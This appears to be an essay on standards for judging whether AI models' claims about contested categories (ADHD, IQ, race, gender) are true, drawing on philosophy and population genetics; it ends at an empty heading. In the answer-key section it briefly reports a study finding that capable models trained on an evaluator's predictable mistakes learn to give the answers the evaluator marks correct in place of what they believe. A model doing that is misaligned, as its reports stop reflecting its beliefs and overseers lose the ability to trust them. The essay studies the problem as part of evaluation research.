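# Truthfulness standards for claims about contested and socially constructed categories

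## What makes these claims hard to check

A contested category is a way of sorting people or mental states whose validity, boundaries or meaning informed people dispute. Examples include psychiatric diagnoses, races, genders and levels of intelligence. People ask AI models about all of these, with questions such as "Is ADHD real?", "What does an IQ of 120 mean?", "Is race biological?" or "Was Asperger's abolished?"

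It is hard to mark a model's replies to these questions right or wrong, and lack of knowledge is only part of the reason. The Asperger's question is the easiest of the four. Asperger's disorder was a separate diagnosis in DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, but not in DSM-5, which replaced it in 2013. *DSM-5 and autism*, a guide to the change from the charity Autism Speaks, quotes the manual's instruction that people with a well-established Asperger's diagnosis "should be given the diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder". Those people still had all the traits that led to their original diagnosis, and the guide includes an entry for families who want to keep the old name too. A model could therefore defend either "yes" or "no" as an answer, though it is not in dispute that the DSM dropped the diagnosis in 2013.

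### Three ways to dispute one sentence

ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) is a diagnosis for lasting inattention, or hyperactivity and impulsiveness, that interferes with a person's life. In August 2026, The Spectator's *Is the ADHD myth unravelling?* (2026), an opinion piece about a television documentary, said that many scientists now see the condition as more of a "social construct" than a real illness. Three months later, over a hundred researchers and clinicians updated their International Consensus Statement on ADHD, which its senior author presented as a remedy for misinformation, according to the University of Southampton's *New international consensus statement separates ADHD fact from fiction* (2026). People can disagree in three different ways about the sentence that seems to divide the two camps, "ADHD is a real disorder."

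People who mean the same thing by "ADHD" can still disagree about the evidence. The ADHD consensus statement attributes 75–80% of the variation in people's risk of ADHD to their genes and describes medication as safe and effective. A critic may read the same studies and think the genetic figure is too high or the drug trials were too short. Better studies could resolve this disagreement.

People can also disagree about what "real" means. One person may call ADHD real because the people who have it are not pretending and their difficulties are serious, while another may call it real only if it is a single condition with a definite boundary, as measles is. Both could accept every finding in the consensus statement, including that no single test or brain scan is enough for an accurate diagnosis, and still disagree about whether ADHD is real. Its high heritability does not settle the question,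 because height is also highly heritable and has no natural cutoff below which people are short.

To call a state a disorder is to judge that something has gone wrong. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026), written for the British government, notes that traits such as inattention occur to varying degrees across the population, and that diagnosis depends on their severity, persistence and impact on functioning. Deciding how much impact is enough takes a value judgment. Two teachers may agree about everything a ten-year-old does in class and about what the word "disorder" means, yet disagree about whether the child has one because they differ on how long a ten-year-old ought to sit still. "ADHD is a disorder" is therefore a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim in which at least one term has a value judgment built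 into its definition. "ADHD is overdiagnosed" is also a mixed claim, because counting surplus diagnoses requires a prior view of who ought to have one. The review said it "cannot conclude that overdiagnosis is occurring at scale", but warned of an increased risk of it, as Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis* reported.

Actual arguments mix disputes over evidence with disputes over what words mean, which may be why they last. *Historical development of ADHD from 1753 to 2026* traces a controversy over the diagnosis's validity and boundaries that was already under way in the 1990s. It also covers a series of consensus statements that experts wrote in response, from one by the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 to one by an international group of 80 authors, which contained 208 separate statements. A survey of the research can settle much of the dispute over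 evidence, but it can do much less to resolve a disagreement with someone who means something else by "real".

### The basic terms

A category is any way of sorting things. A kind is a category whose members share enough to support explanation or prediction beyond the label itself. Gold is a kind because a chemist who learns that a ring is gold can predict its melting point without testing it. "People born on a Tuesday" is a precise category but not a kind, since learning that someone belongs to it tells her nothing else about them. When people ask whether ADHD is real, they may be asking, among other things, whether it is a kind. Complaints that a diagnosis has spread too far reflect the same worry. *Has autism spectrum become too wide?* (Carey, 2026) reported a pioneering psychologist's call to overhaul the definition of autism, which raised the question of whether the people under the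 label still have enough in common for it to be informative.

A construct is an attribute that can't be observed directly and must be inferred from test results or behaviour. Intelligence is the usual example, and an IQ score is several steps removed from it. Most modern IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. On these tests, a score of 120 is (120 − 100) / 15, or about 1.33 standard deviations above average, which on a bell curve is higher than roughly 91% of the comparison group. Some tests in the Cattell series use a standard deviation of 24, so a score of 120 is only 0.83 standard deviations above average and higher than about 80% of the group. A score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale. Even then, it only gives a person's rank. Whether that rank reflects intelligence depends on construct validity,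 the degree to which evidence and theory support treating a test's scores as measurements of the construct.

A framework-relative claim is a claim that something holds under a named scheme, such as a diagnostic manual, a statute or a census. Examples are "This score is higher than 91% of the comparison group's on this test" and "Asperger's is not a separate diagnosis under DSM-5." Such claims are the easiest in the field to check, since the checker only has to consult the scheme. They also commit the speaker to very little, since a person can grant that DSM-5 has no Asperger's entry and still think the committee made a mistake.

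An ambiguous sentence can be checked only after someone picks a reading, which is one definite proposition the sentence can be taken to express. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a proposal for developing and governing AI that does not lie, gives the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world," which is true if it is about height above sea level and false if it is about volume. "Is race biological?" is ambiguous in the same way. It could be about whether the visible traits people use to assign race are inherited, or about whether human genetic variation falls into a few sharply separate groups, and answering one of these questions does not answer the other.

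### What someone can assert with a category

A category's name usually appears in a model's output as part of a claim, and what a checker has to find out depends on the kind of claim.

| Assertion | Example | What a checker has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The category exists | "There is such a thing as ADHD" | Which sense of "exists" the speaker intends, and whether anything meets it |
| Someone belongs to it | "My son has ADHD" | The criteria for membership, and the facts about the boy |
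| Its members differ on average | "Children with ADHD get lower marks" | The averages, and who sorted the children into groups |
| It causes something | "ADHD cost him his job" | What would have happened without it |
| It is good or useful to have | "A diagnosis would help him" | The likely effects, and what counts as help |

Evidence for one kind of claim does not carry over to another. For example, the University of Southampton reports that white children in the United States are consistently more likely to be diagnosed with ADHD and to receive treatment. This is an average difference in who receives the diagnosis. A model that restated it as "ADHD is more common among white children" would be making a claim about who has the condition, which the finding does not support.

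Whether a person belongs to a category can depend on details of the classification scheme that have nothing to do with the person. Under DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision of the manual, a child needs at least six of nine symptoms of inattention, or six of nine of hyperactivity and impulsiveness, to meet the symptom threshold for ADHD. From the age of 17, five are enough. A girl with exactly five symptoms of inattention and few of the others therefore falls short at 16 and meets the threshold on her next birthday, even though nothing else about her has changed. The claim "She meets the DSM-5-TR threshold" can become true overnight in this way, but "She has ADHD" should not if it is meant to describe her brain.

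Some cases may have no answer to find. The psychiatrist Aftab (2026), in *The Unbearable Blurriness of Autism*, writes about patients whose symptoms are so mild, so many or so spread out that several diagnoses fit loosely and none fits well. He compares them to a pixelated photograph. A blurred photograph of a real person has a particular face behind it, even if nobody can now recover it, but if the blur was generated from scratch, there is "no truth of the matter" about whose face it is. If some patients are like the generated blur, a confident "yes, this is autism" and a confident "no" are both more precise than the facts allow, and a tester who insists on either one is mistaken regardless of how the model answers.

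A causal claim such as "he loses things because he has ADHD" can do little more than repeat the diagnosis, because the manual lists losing things as a symptom of inattention. Claims about usefulness need separate evidence, since neither the existence of a condition nor the usefulness of diagnosing it establishes the other. A parent could be certain that ADHD exists and still doubt that the label would help a particular child. The Department of Health and Social Care review describes diagnosis as clinically necessary and personally meaningful for many people, but harmful when it is inaccurate or when others use it poorly.

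### Truthfulness and honesty

What would it be for a model to tell the truth about any of this? Evans and colleagues separate two properties that everyday talk tends to merge. A system is truthful if whatever it states is true, and honest if whatever it states is something it believes. They add a third property, being undeluded, and write all three as conditions on every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
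- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that states only what it believes (honest) and believes only what is true (undeluded) must also be truthful. An honest system can still state falsehoods if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose a model trained mostly on older textbooks believes that Asperger's is still a separate diagnosis in the current DSM. If it tells a user so, it is being honest, but its statement is false. Under these strict definitions, a system that never states anything is trivially honest and truthful. In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, and in particular if it avoids negligent falsehoods, which AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

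An evaluator can check truthfulness without a theory of the model's mind. She can check the sentence about Asperger's against the DSM, for example. To test honesty, she would have to know what the model believes, and in 2021 Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to a system like GPT-3. Methods for looking inside models have improved since, and according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), they can in some cases determine what a system assesses to be true. Where they cannot, honesty is "operationally undefined". Evans and colleagues also saw a loophole in rewarding honesty alone, since a system that benefits from making false statements can pass the honesty check by coming to believe them.

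Judging models by truthfulness has the advantage that the evaluator doesn't have to ask what the model believes, but she still has to work out what its claims mean. Evans and colleagues take a minimal view of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. On this view, "race is biological" is true if and only if race is biological, which doesn't resolve the sentence's ambiguity.

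*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap, though its approach is more formal. It represents the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and treats each question as referring to one of them. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the system thinks most probable. This works well for the paper's example of a system that reports the weather, because the sun was either shining or not. But the paper explicitly assumes that each question refers unambiguously to a variable in a language that the developers and the system share. "Is ADHD real?" refers to several variables, or perhaps to none. The honesty standard doesn't solve this, because a model with no single belief that corresponds to the question has no most probable value to report.

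### What goes in the answer key

Researchers usually evaluate a model by asking it a set of questions and scoring each response against a reference answer, which can be a single answer or a set of facts. If the reference answer is wrong, the model can lose marks for a correct response.

Training a model on such scores can do further damage. Friedl and colleagues proved that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable system will learn to give the answers the evaluator would mark correct instead of the ones it believes. If the people who write the answer key always score "real" as though it meant "has a definite edge in the brain", a capable model will learn to answer as though it meant that too.

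In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) objected more broadly that people choose the "ground truth", the developers' term for whatever they measure a model against, and that people differ. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had 40 English-speaking workers judge which answers were best, and noted significant disagreement among them. Munn and colleagues concluded that this supposedly objective truth is always subjective. That conclusion is too strong, because somebody also has to choose what an answer key gives as the boiling point of water, and can choose correctly. With a contested category, though, whoever writes the key also has to choose what the category means, and often has to make a value judgment too.

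It is hard to write a reference answer when the category itself is in dispute, as in "Is ADHD real?" The consensus statement supports a plain "yes", but that answer key could penalise a model that accurately explained how the traits shade into ordinary behaviour. A plain "no" would penalise a model for reporting that the impairment is real. "Experts disagree" would reward a model for being vague about things researchers know fairly well, since more than a hundred experts from 29 countries have just agreed on a long list of findings. The same difficulty comes up for IQ, race, gender and autism.

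## Whether claims about socially constructed things can be true, with race as the test case

The Spectator's piece set "social construct" against "real illness", as if ADHD had to be one or the other. People draw the same contrast about race, gender and IQ. Behind it there is often an argument that, if it worked, would leave an answer key for contested categories with nothing to record:

1. X is socially constructed.
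2. Whatever is socially constructed depends on people's minds for its existence.
3. Whatever depends on people's minds for its existence is a matter of opinion.
4. So there are no facts about X.

"Socially constructed" can mean caused by social practices or made up of them. The argument works only if the phrase has the same meaning in lines 1 and 2, and in practice it seldom does. Line 3 is false under either meaning.

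### Money, borders and opinions

Money is the usual counterexample to line 3. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, notes that nothing in the physics or chemistry of a piece of paper makes it a twenty-dollar bill. That takes laws, a treasury and, above all, people who treat the paper as money. Searle calls such features observer-relative, and his rough test for them is whether the thing could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. A twenty-dollar bill could not have, unlike the gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon. Yet a shopper who thinks the bill is a fifty is wrong.

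In Searle's view, people miss this because "objective" has two senses. A thing is ontologically objective if it exists regardless of what anyone thinks or feels, as mountains do. Pains are ontologically subjective because they exist only when someone feels them. A statement is epistemically objective if its truth does not depend on the attitudes of whoever is judging it. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is epistemically objective, but "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is not. Line 3 moves from a claim about how things exist to a claim about how people can know them. Money depends on human attitudes to exist, but a historian who despises money can still find out whether a coin was legal tender in 1850.

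Borders work the same way. Searle imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. The wall decays until only a line of stones is left, but people still accept that they are not supposed to cross it. The stones could not stop anyone, so the boundary now exists only because people recognise it. A stranger who steps over the line has still crossed the boundary, even if he does not know it is there.

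Collective attitudes can change over time and differ between places, so claims that rest on them need a date and a location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* cites Michael Root's observation that someone Americans class as Black would probably not count as Black in Brazil. If race is a local institution, as Root holds, "she is Black in the United States" and "she is not Black in Brazil" can both be true of the same woman, much as a couple can be married under one country's law and not under another's. A community can also be wrong about its own social facts. Everyone in a town might sincerely deny that its landlords turn away Black tenants, even though letting records show that they do.

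### Constructing the idea and constructing the thing

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking listed books on the social construction of topics from authorship to Zulu nationalism, and asked what exactly each author thought people had constructed. One book was about the classification "woman refugee" in Canada, which legislators, social workers, lawyers, activists and the women themselves had shaped. Its subject was this classification rather than the obvious fact that wars and persecution turn women into refugees. Hacking argued that a claim about the construction of X is very often a claim about the idea of X.

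The history of an idea does not settle whether the thing it describes exists. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, but the vote did not change Pluto itself. Similarly, showing that eighteenth-century naturalists devised a racial scheme for their own reasons does not settle whether the scheme matches anything in human biology, or whether people created something new by applying it to one another. Classifying people can change them, as it did some of the refugees Hacking discusses. A later section covers such changes.

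Hacking also noticed that people call something a construct only when others take it for granted. The basic claim is that the thing need not have existed, or need not be as it is. Many writers add that it is bad and that we would be better off without it. These are value judgments and need their own defence. A person can think that racial classification has done great harm and also that there are facts about who is classified as which race.

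The philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between causal and constitutive construction matters most for line 2. Something is causally constructed if social factors help bring it about or shape it. It is constitutively constructed if social factors are part of what it is to be that thing, so that a definition has to mention them. Poodles are causally constructed because dog breeders produced them, but being a poodle is a matter of anatomy and descent, so they would still be poodles if all humans vanished. Landlords are constitutively constructed because being a landlord depends on property law. Without that law there would be no landlords, even if the same people and buildings remained. Line 2 is therefore false of things that are only causally constructed.

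A causally constructed category can also be biologically real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Philip Kitcher suggested that laws against interracial marriage might have made African Americans a partly isolated breeding population, which he called "both biologically real and socially constructed". Philosophers disagree about which sense of construction matters more in politics. *The Relevance of Causal Social Construction* (Marques 2017) challenges the view that the constitutive sense matters more for achieving social justice.

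Claims that someone belongs to a socially constructed category can all be false if the category's definition includes something false. If a witch is a woman with powers from the devil, for example, then "she is a witch" was false every time courts and neighbours said it, despite the elaborate practice they built around the category. It was still true that no witches existed and that the courts had convicted particular women of witchcraft. Some philosophers think the definition of race also includes something false, and whether they are right depends partly on genetics.

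### What geneticists have measured

In its historical sense, "race" meant one of a few separate groups whose members all share an inherited biological foundation that nobody outside the group has. François Bernier, who published the first important version of the idea in 1684, counted four or five races, and Kant counted four. If they had been right about the biology, we would expect a large part of human genetic variation to lie between races.

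Lewontin (1972), in *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, measured how much human genetic diversity lies between races. He took 17 genes, mostly for blood groups and blood proteins, and sorted the populations for which he had data into seven races. For each gene he calculated a diversity score, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the frequency of each version of the gene. The score is zero when everyone has the same version and rises as the versions become more equally common. He calculated it for single populations, for whole races and for the species. He attributed the increase from populations to races to differences between populations of the same race, and the increase from races to the species to differences between races.

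One version of the Duffy blood group gene, for example, had a frequency of 41% in the populations Lewontin classed as Caucasian, 7% in the African ones and 100% in the Oceanian ones. The gene's diversity score averaged 0.597 within populations and 0.695 within races, and was 0.938 for the whole species. Variation within populations therefore made up 0.597 / 0.938, or about 64% of the total, differences between populations of the same race about 10%, and differences between races about 26%. This was the largest racial share of any gene in the study. Averaged over all the genes, 85.4% of the variation was within populations, 8.3% was between populations of the same race, and 6.3% was between races. Lewontin concluded that racial classification has "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance".

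Lewontin's arithmetic was careless, but his result holds up. Half a century later, Winther redid the calculations in *Lewontin (1972)* and found errors for every gene except one. His corrected figures put 86% of variation within populations, 7% between populations of the same race, and 7% between races. The shares also depend on how researchers draw the groups. Jorde and Wooding (2004), in *Genetic variation, classification and race*, put 10–15% of variation between Africa, Asia and Europe. People tend to expect a bigger number because they judge by appearance. Novembre (2022) explains in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* that a typical stretch of the genome varies much less between the traditional races than skin pigmentation and the other features by which people defined those races.

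Groups can still be detectable when only a small share of genetic variation lies between them. In *Human genetic diversity* (2003), Edwards objected that Lewontin had looked at genes one at a time, when most of the information that distinguishes populations is in the correlations between genes. Suppose that at each of 100 independent places in the genome, version A has a frequency of 60% in one population and 40% in another of equal size. At any one place, two gene copies drawn from the combined population differ 50% of the time, and two drawn from the same population differ 48% of the time, so only 0.02 / 0.50, or 4%, of the variation lies between the populations. Guessing someone's population from one place succeeds 60% of the time. If we instead take one copy from each of the 100 places and count the As, people in one population average 60 and people in the other average 40, with a standard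 deviation of about 4.9 in both. Guessing by whether the count is above or below 50 succeeds about 98% of the time.

Real data show a similar pattern. Rosenberg, Pritchard and colleagues, in *Genetic structure of human populations* (2002), examined 377 genetic markers in 1,056 people from 52 populations. Differences among individuals within a population accounted for 93–95% of the variation, and differences among major groups for only 3–5%. A program that sorted the people by their markers, without information about where they came from, still produced six main clusters, five of which corresponded to major geographic regions.

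The researchers choose the number of clusters before the program starts. With two, one cluster was centered on Africa and the other on the Americas. With five, the clusters were roughly Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Oceania, and a single region stretching from Europe through the Middle East to Central and South Asia. With six, the extra cluster consisted largely of the Kalash, a small, isolated people in northwest Pakistan. If the five clusters are races simply because the program found them, the same reasoning would make the Kalash a race too. Individuals could belong partly to several clusters, and the clusters reflected many small differences in how common gene variants were. Of 4,199 variants that appeared more than once, almost half occurred in every region, and only 7.4% were found in just one, where they were usually rare.

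Serre and Pääbo asked whether the clusters were an effect of where the researchers had sampled. Their paper, *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity Within and Among Continents* (2004), found that if one samples people evenly from around the globe, gene frequencies change gradually, with no discrete clusters. Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues replied in *Clines, clusters, and the effect of study design* (2005), which used 993 markers. They found that with enough markers and a large enough sample, people still fell into clusters that matched the major regions, although some people from places in between had mixed membership. The two findings are more compatible than the exchange suggests, because genetic differences mostly accumulate gradually with distance, but with small extra jumps across barriers such as oceans, the Sahara and the Himalayas, which a program can detect with enough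 data.

So the clustering shows that a person's genome contains a lot of information about where their ancestors lived. It doesn't show how many races there are, or that sharp lines separate them. It also isn't evidence of differences in ability or character, since the markers were mostly stretches of repeated DNA with no known function.

In *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine told researchers not to use race as a proxy for human genetic variation, and to choose labels that suit each study's purpose and explain the choice. For many kinds of study, it preferred measures of genetic similarity. Race can still carry some statistical information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an African American patient is more likely to find a bone marrow match among African American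 donors than among white ones, and Hacking defended recruiting donors by race for that reason. Dorothy Roberts has warned that racial categories in medicine lend support to ideas of biological hierarchy. This is an objection to using the categories and does not show that the bone marrow figures are wrong.

### What would make "she is Black" true

Philosophers who accept all of these measurements still disagree about what race is. The table lists five positions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, and the last column shows how each applies to a dark-skinned woman from Papua New Guinea who moves to an American city. Strangers there assume her ancestors came from Africa and treat her as they treat other people they see as Black.

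| What race is | What would make "she is Black" true | Is the Papuan woman Black? |
|---|---|---|
| A biological population (Quayshawn Spencer) | Her ancestry is mainly from the African continental population | No |
| A minimal biological kind (Michael Hardimon) | She belongs to a group with African ancestry and the visible features that go with it | No |
| A social position (Sally Haslanger) | People read her body as a sign of African ancestry, and this helps to put her in a subordinate position | Yes, in that city |
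| A cultural reality (Chike Jeffers) | She belongs to a group that appearance and ancestry mark out and that has a distinctive culture | Probably not |
| Nothing (Anthony Appiah's earlier view, Naomi Zack) | No fact would | No |

Spencer counts something as biologically real if biologists use it in successful research and have good grounds for doing so. Population geneticists use five continental populations, and he argues that these match the racial categories of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which Americans commonly use to report their race. He claims only that the OMB's usage reflects one dominant meaning of "race" among several.

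The match between the OMB's categories and the genetic clusters is the weak part of his case. The OMB's 1997 standard counted people with origins in the Indian subcontinent as Asian, while the five-cluster analysis grouped Pakistani populations mainly with Europeans. In 2024 the OMB moved people of Middle Eastern and North African origin from the "White" category to a new one, although their genes hadn't changed. Showing that races are populations also doesn't show that a particular woman has a race. Michael Diamond-Hunter examined one well-developed definition of a biological population and found that, under it, races might be populations while individual people have no race.

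Hardimon's claim is more modest and so harder to refute. He rejects the old idea of races with inherited moral and intellectual characters, and keeps only the claim that people differ in colour and shape in ways that correspond to their geographical ancestry, which nobody seriously denies. Because this claim is so modest, it gives little help in drawing boundaries between races. It doesn't settle how many races there are, or what to call someone whose grandparents came from three continents.

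Haslanger defines race by social hierarchy. A group is a race if people observe or imagine that its members have bodily features that point to ancestry in a certain region, if those features mark the members out for a subordinate or privileged position, and if this helps keep them in that position. The Papuan woman counts as Black on this definition because of the ancestry people attribute to her, even if they only imagine it. A fully equal society would have no races. Joshua Glasgow objects that we can imagine any social fact disappearing while race remains. People who share his intuition will think Haslanger's account describes racism better than it describes race. She could answer that intuitions about the word "race" are poor evidence about what the practice of racial classification does.

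Jeffers agrees with Haslanger that unequal power created races, but denies that race consists in unequal power. He writes that being Black can't be reduced to stigma and disadvantage, because there is "also joy in blackness", and a shared culture could outlast racism. Hardimon replies that culture belongs to ethnicity. He thinks a race could lose its whole pattern of culture and still be the same race.

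Appiah and Zack argued in the 1990s and early 2000s that there are no races. Zack considered possible biological bases for race, from essences to genealogy, and rejected them all. Skin tone varies gradually, for instance, and blood types vary independently of it. Appiah argued that the word "race", given its history, could only refer to a group with its own distinctive genes, which only a highly isolated group would have. The Amish might be such a group, but African Americans are not, so the concept does not fit the people it is supposed to describe. In later work Appiah gave more weight to racial identities, which exist when people apply a label, identify with it and treat one another according to it. On this view, "people treat her as Black" can be true even though "she is Black", taken strictly, is not.

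This argument depends on the premise that a race must have some set of genes that no other race has. Kitcher points out that no single genetic feature separates one species of mosquito from another either, and biologists still use the concept of species. If we relax the requirement for races too, Spencer's and Hardimon's positions become tenable again. More sequencing can't settle how strict the requirement should be, because that depends on what the word "race" means. The next section discusses disputes of this kind.

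Some claims about race can be checked without settling the debate. Americans choose their own answers to the census question on race, so "she reported her race as Black on the census" is a framework-relative claim that can be checked against the form. The OMB's definition is less useful for explaining what race is, because it is circular. It defines a Black person as one with origins in any of the "Black racial groups of Africa".

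Philosophers tend to favour a social account of race, but they are not close to unanimous. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 63.4% of the 1,649 philosophers who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey's question on race accepted or leaned towards the view that it is social, 18.7% that it is biological and 15.0% that it is unreal, while 24.3% gave some other answer. The percentages add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer. Only 11.5% chose "biological" alone, so nearly two in five of those who chose it also chose something else. Among 944 philosophers asked separately what to do with racial categories, 40.4% favoured eliminating them, 32.3% revising them and 8.2% preserving them. More philosophers wanted to eliminate the categories than thought race unreal, which makes sense if many of them regard race as real and harmful.

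### Reading "race is a social construct"

Most of the trouble with this sentence arises because it can express many different propositions. People who use it mean some of those listed below, and their opponents take them to mean others.

| Reading | Standing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People drew up the racial categories and could have drawn them differently | Well supported | The number of races and the lines between them have varied by author, country and census |
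| No biological trait belongs to all and only the members of a race | Well supported | Groups differ in how common gene variants are, and the differences are mostly gradual |
| The human genome shows no geographic pattern | False | A few hundred markers are enough to sort most people by region of ancestry |
| The visible traits people use to assign race are not inherited | False | Parents pass on skin colour and hair texture, though not the importance people attach to them |
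| There are no facts about race | False | Who gets classified as what, and how others then treat them, are matters of record |
| Society caused the differences between racial groups | Varies | True of who has trouble hailing a taxi, false of skin pigment, and in need of separate evidence for each difference |
| Being of a certain race consists in having a social position | Open | Haslanger defends it, and Spencer, Hardimon and Jeffers each reject it |
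| Nothing biological deserves the name "race" | Open | The answer depends on how much the name requires |

A plain "yes" to "Is race a social construct?" is therefore correct if the question is about how people drew up the categories or about shared traits, but wrong if the listener takes it to mean that ancestry is a fiction. A plain "no" has the opposite problem, and a listener could easily hear it as endorsing the separate races that Bernier and Kant believed in.

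On 27 March 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History*, that criticised an exhibition at the Smithsonian American Art Museum for promoting the view that race is "not a biological reality but a social construct". The order quoted the exhibition's statement that "Race is a human invention." The evidence supports that statement if it is about racial categories. The phrase "not a biological reality" is harder to judge because it could mean several things. It is true if it means that there are no races with a shared essence and sharp boundaries, and false if it means that ancestry leaves no trace in the genome. If it means that no human population is worth calling a race, it is a claim on which Spencer and Zack disagree. The order does not specify which of these claims it rejects, so a model asked whether the museum or the president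 was right would have to distinguish them to answer truthfully.

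## When the dispute is over what a word means, with gender as the test case

The dispute between Spencer and Zack over whether races exist is largely about what the word "race" requires. Arguments about who is a woman often take this form. Suppose Anna is a thirty-year-old trans woman. Doctors recorded her sex as male at birth, she thinks of herself as a woman, and most people she meets take her for one. Two of her colleagues know all this, but one says "Anna is a woman" and the other says she isn't. It is not obvious what further fact about Anna could show either colleague to be wrong.

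### Dropping the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. He starts from a story told by William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, and once they separate these two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

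People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't need definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about. This new disagreement has to be part of the old one, which means, roughly, that settling it would also settle the old one. If they find such a sentence, their dispute is at least partly about something other than language, and if they can't, it is probably verbal. Chalmers allows a rare exception for concepts so basic that the language has no other words for them. He also excludes disagreements about how people ought to use the disputed word, since those are still about the word.

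Anna's colleagues can try this by avoiding "woman" and its near-synonyms. They may find that they agree about her body, her history, her view of herself and how strangers treat her, in which case their dispute is verbal, like the one about the squirrel. Or they may find that one of them believes in an innate sense of gender and the other denies that one exists, which is a dispute about psychology. They may also disagree about whether Anna should play in the women's football league. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence. An answer key that marks "Are trans women women?" as merely a question of semantics therefore relies on a guess about who is asking.

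If each colleague uses "woman" in their own sense, both statements are true. If both intend the word to mean whatever English speakers generally mean by it, and speakers generally agree on one meaning, then one of the colleagues is wrong, though about English rather than about Anna.

Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a philosophical dispute merely verbal seems to imply that the parties should declare it over. Chalmers does not think this follows when something important depends on the word. People who agree about what an interrogator did may still have good reason to argue over whether it was torture, because the answer affects what happens to the interrogator. The word "woman" also has consequences when it appears in a statute or on a changing-room door.

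### Words that people fight over

Gallie (1955), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, had a different explanation for arguments that never end. He thought some concepts by their nature involve "endless disputes about their proper uses". His artificial example is a sports championship held by the team that plays best, where there is no rule for comparing different styles of play. Each team's supporters can give good reasons for their choice but can't prove the others wrong.

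Gallie set conditions that a concept must meet to count as essentially contested. It must be appraisive, meaning that it "signifies or accredits some kind of valued achievement" (Gallie, quoted in Pennanen). The achievement must have several parts, which people can describe and rank in different ways, and the concept must be open to change as circumstances change. Each party must know that others contest its use. Gallie added that the rival uses should all derive from an example whose authority everyone accepts, and that the competition between them should help maintain or improve on what that example achieved.

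Democracy fits these conditions well. "Woman" fits some of them, since it combines anatomy, upbringing, social role and self-understanding, people rank these differently, and each side knows the other's view. But it does not meet the condition Gallie put first, because being a woman is not an achievement for which people receive credit. Marossi (2021) points out that Gallie meant his account for a few political concepts, such as democracy and justice, where a disagreement about meaning is also a disagreement about wider values. Disagreements about the meaning of "woman" are often about wider values too.

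When a concept meets the conditions, no general principle determines its one correct use, so "this country is a democracy" can be argued for well or badly but not proved. A dispute is not necessarily of this kind just because it has lasted a long time. Chalmers quotes Ishmael in *Moby-Dick*, who insists against Linnaeus that the whale is a fish. People argued about that too, and almost nobody now agrees with Ishmael.

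### Negotiating over a word, and revising it

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) begins with a case from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals who, like him, use "good" as a general term of praise, but apply it to very different people and actions. The missionary and the cannibals seem to disagree about what is good, and philosophers have often inferred from such cases that both sides must mean the same thing by the word. Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. Their *Metalinguistic Negotiation* defines a metalinguistic negotiation as a dispute in which the speakers "do not assert conflicting contents" but bargain over how to use their words or which concepts to employ.

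On this account, Anna's colleagues may both be saying something true, each in their own sense of "woman", and still have a real disagreement. Each is recommending a way of using the word, and because other people attach rights, courtesies and expectations to it, the colleagues can't both get what they want. There can be good or bad reasons for such a recommendation, but a grader can't use an answer key to mark it true or false, as they could a claim about Anna's birth record.

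Many people on both sides would reject this description. Someone who says that trans women are women, or that they are not, usually believes they are stating a fact, not proposing how a word should be used. A defender of the account can reply that people are sometimes wrong about what they are doing when they argue. Marques's *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* raises the deeper objection that negotiating over words is neither sufficient nor necessary for a genuine dispute about values. It is not sufficient because two paint manufacturers can negotiate over which shade to call "teal" with no moral question between them. It is not necessary because two people who mean the same thing by "cruel" can still disagree about whether cruelty is ever justified. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell restate their own, fairly modest claim that a genuine disagreement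 does not by itself show that the parties mean the same thing, which does not imply that any particular argument about gender is a negotiation.

People can also propose a change of meaning openly. Sally Haslanger distinguishes asking what people think they mean by "woman", what they in fact apply the word to, and what concept would best serve a legitimate purpose. She calls work on the last question ameliorative. An ameliorative definition is better or worse for its purpose, and someone with a different purpose can reasonably reject it. If people adopt it, the new definition determines whether sentences containing the word are true. The standard complaint is that this changes the subject. Someone who asks whether Anna is a woman, and gets an answer based on a definition that a philosopher designed for studying oppression, has not had their question answered. If nobody tells them about the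 change, they will be misled even though the answer is true under the new definition.

### Five views about "woman"

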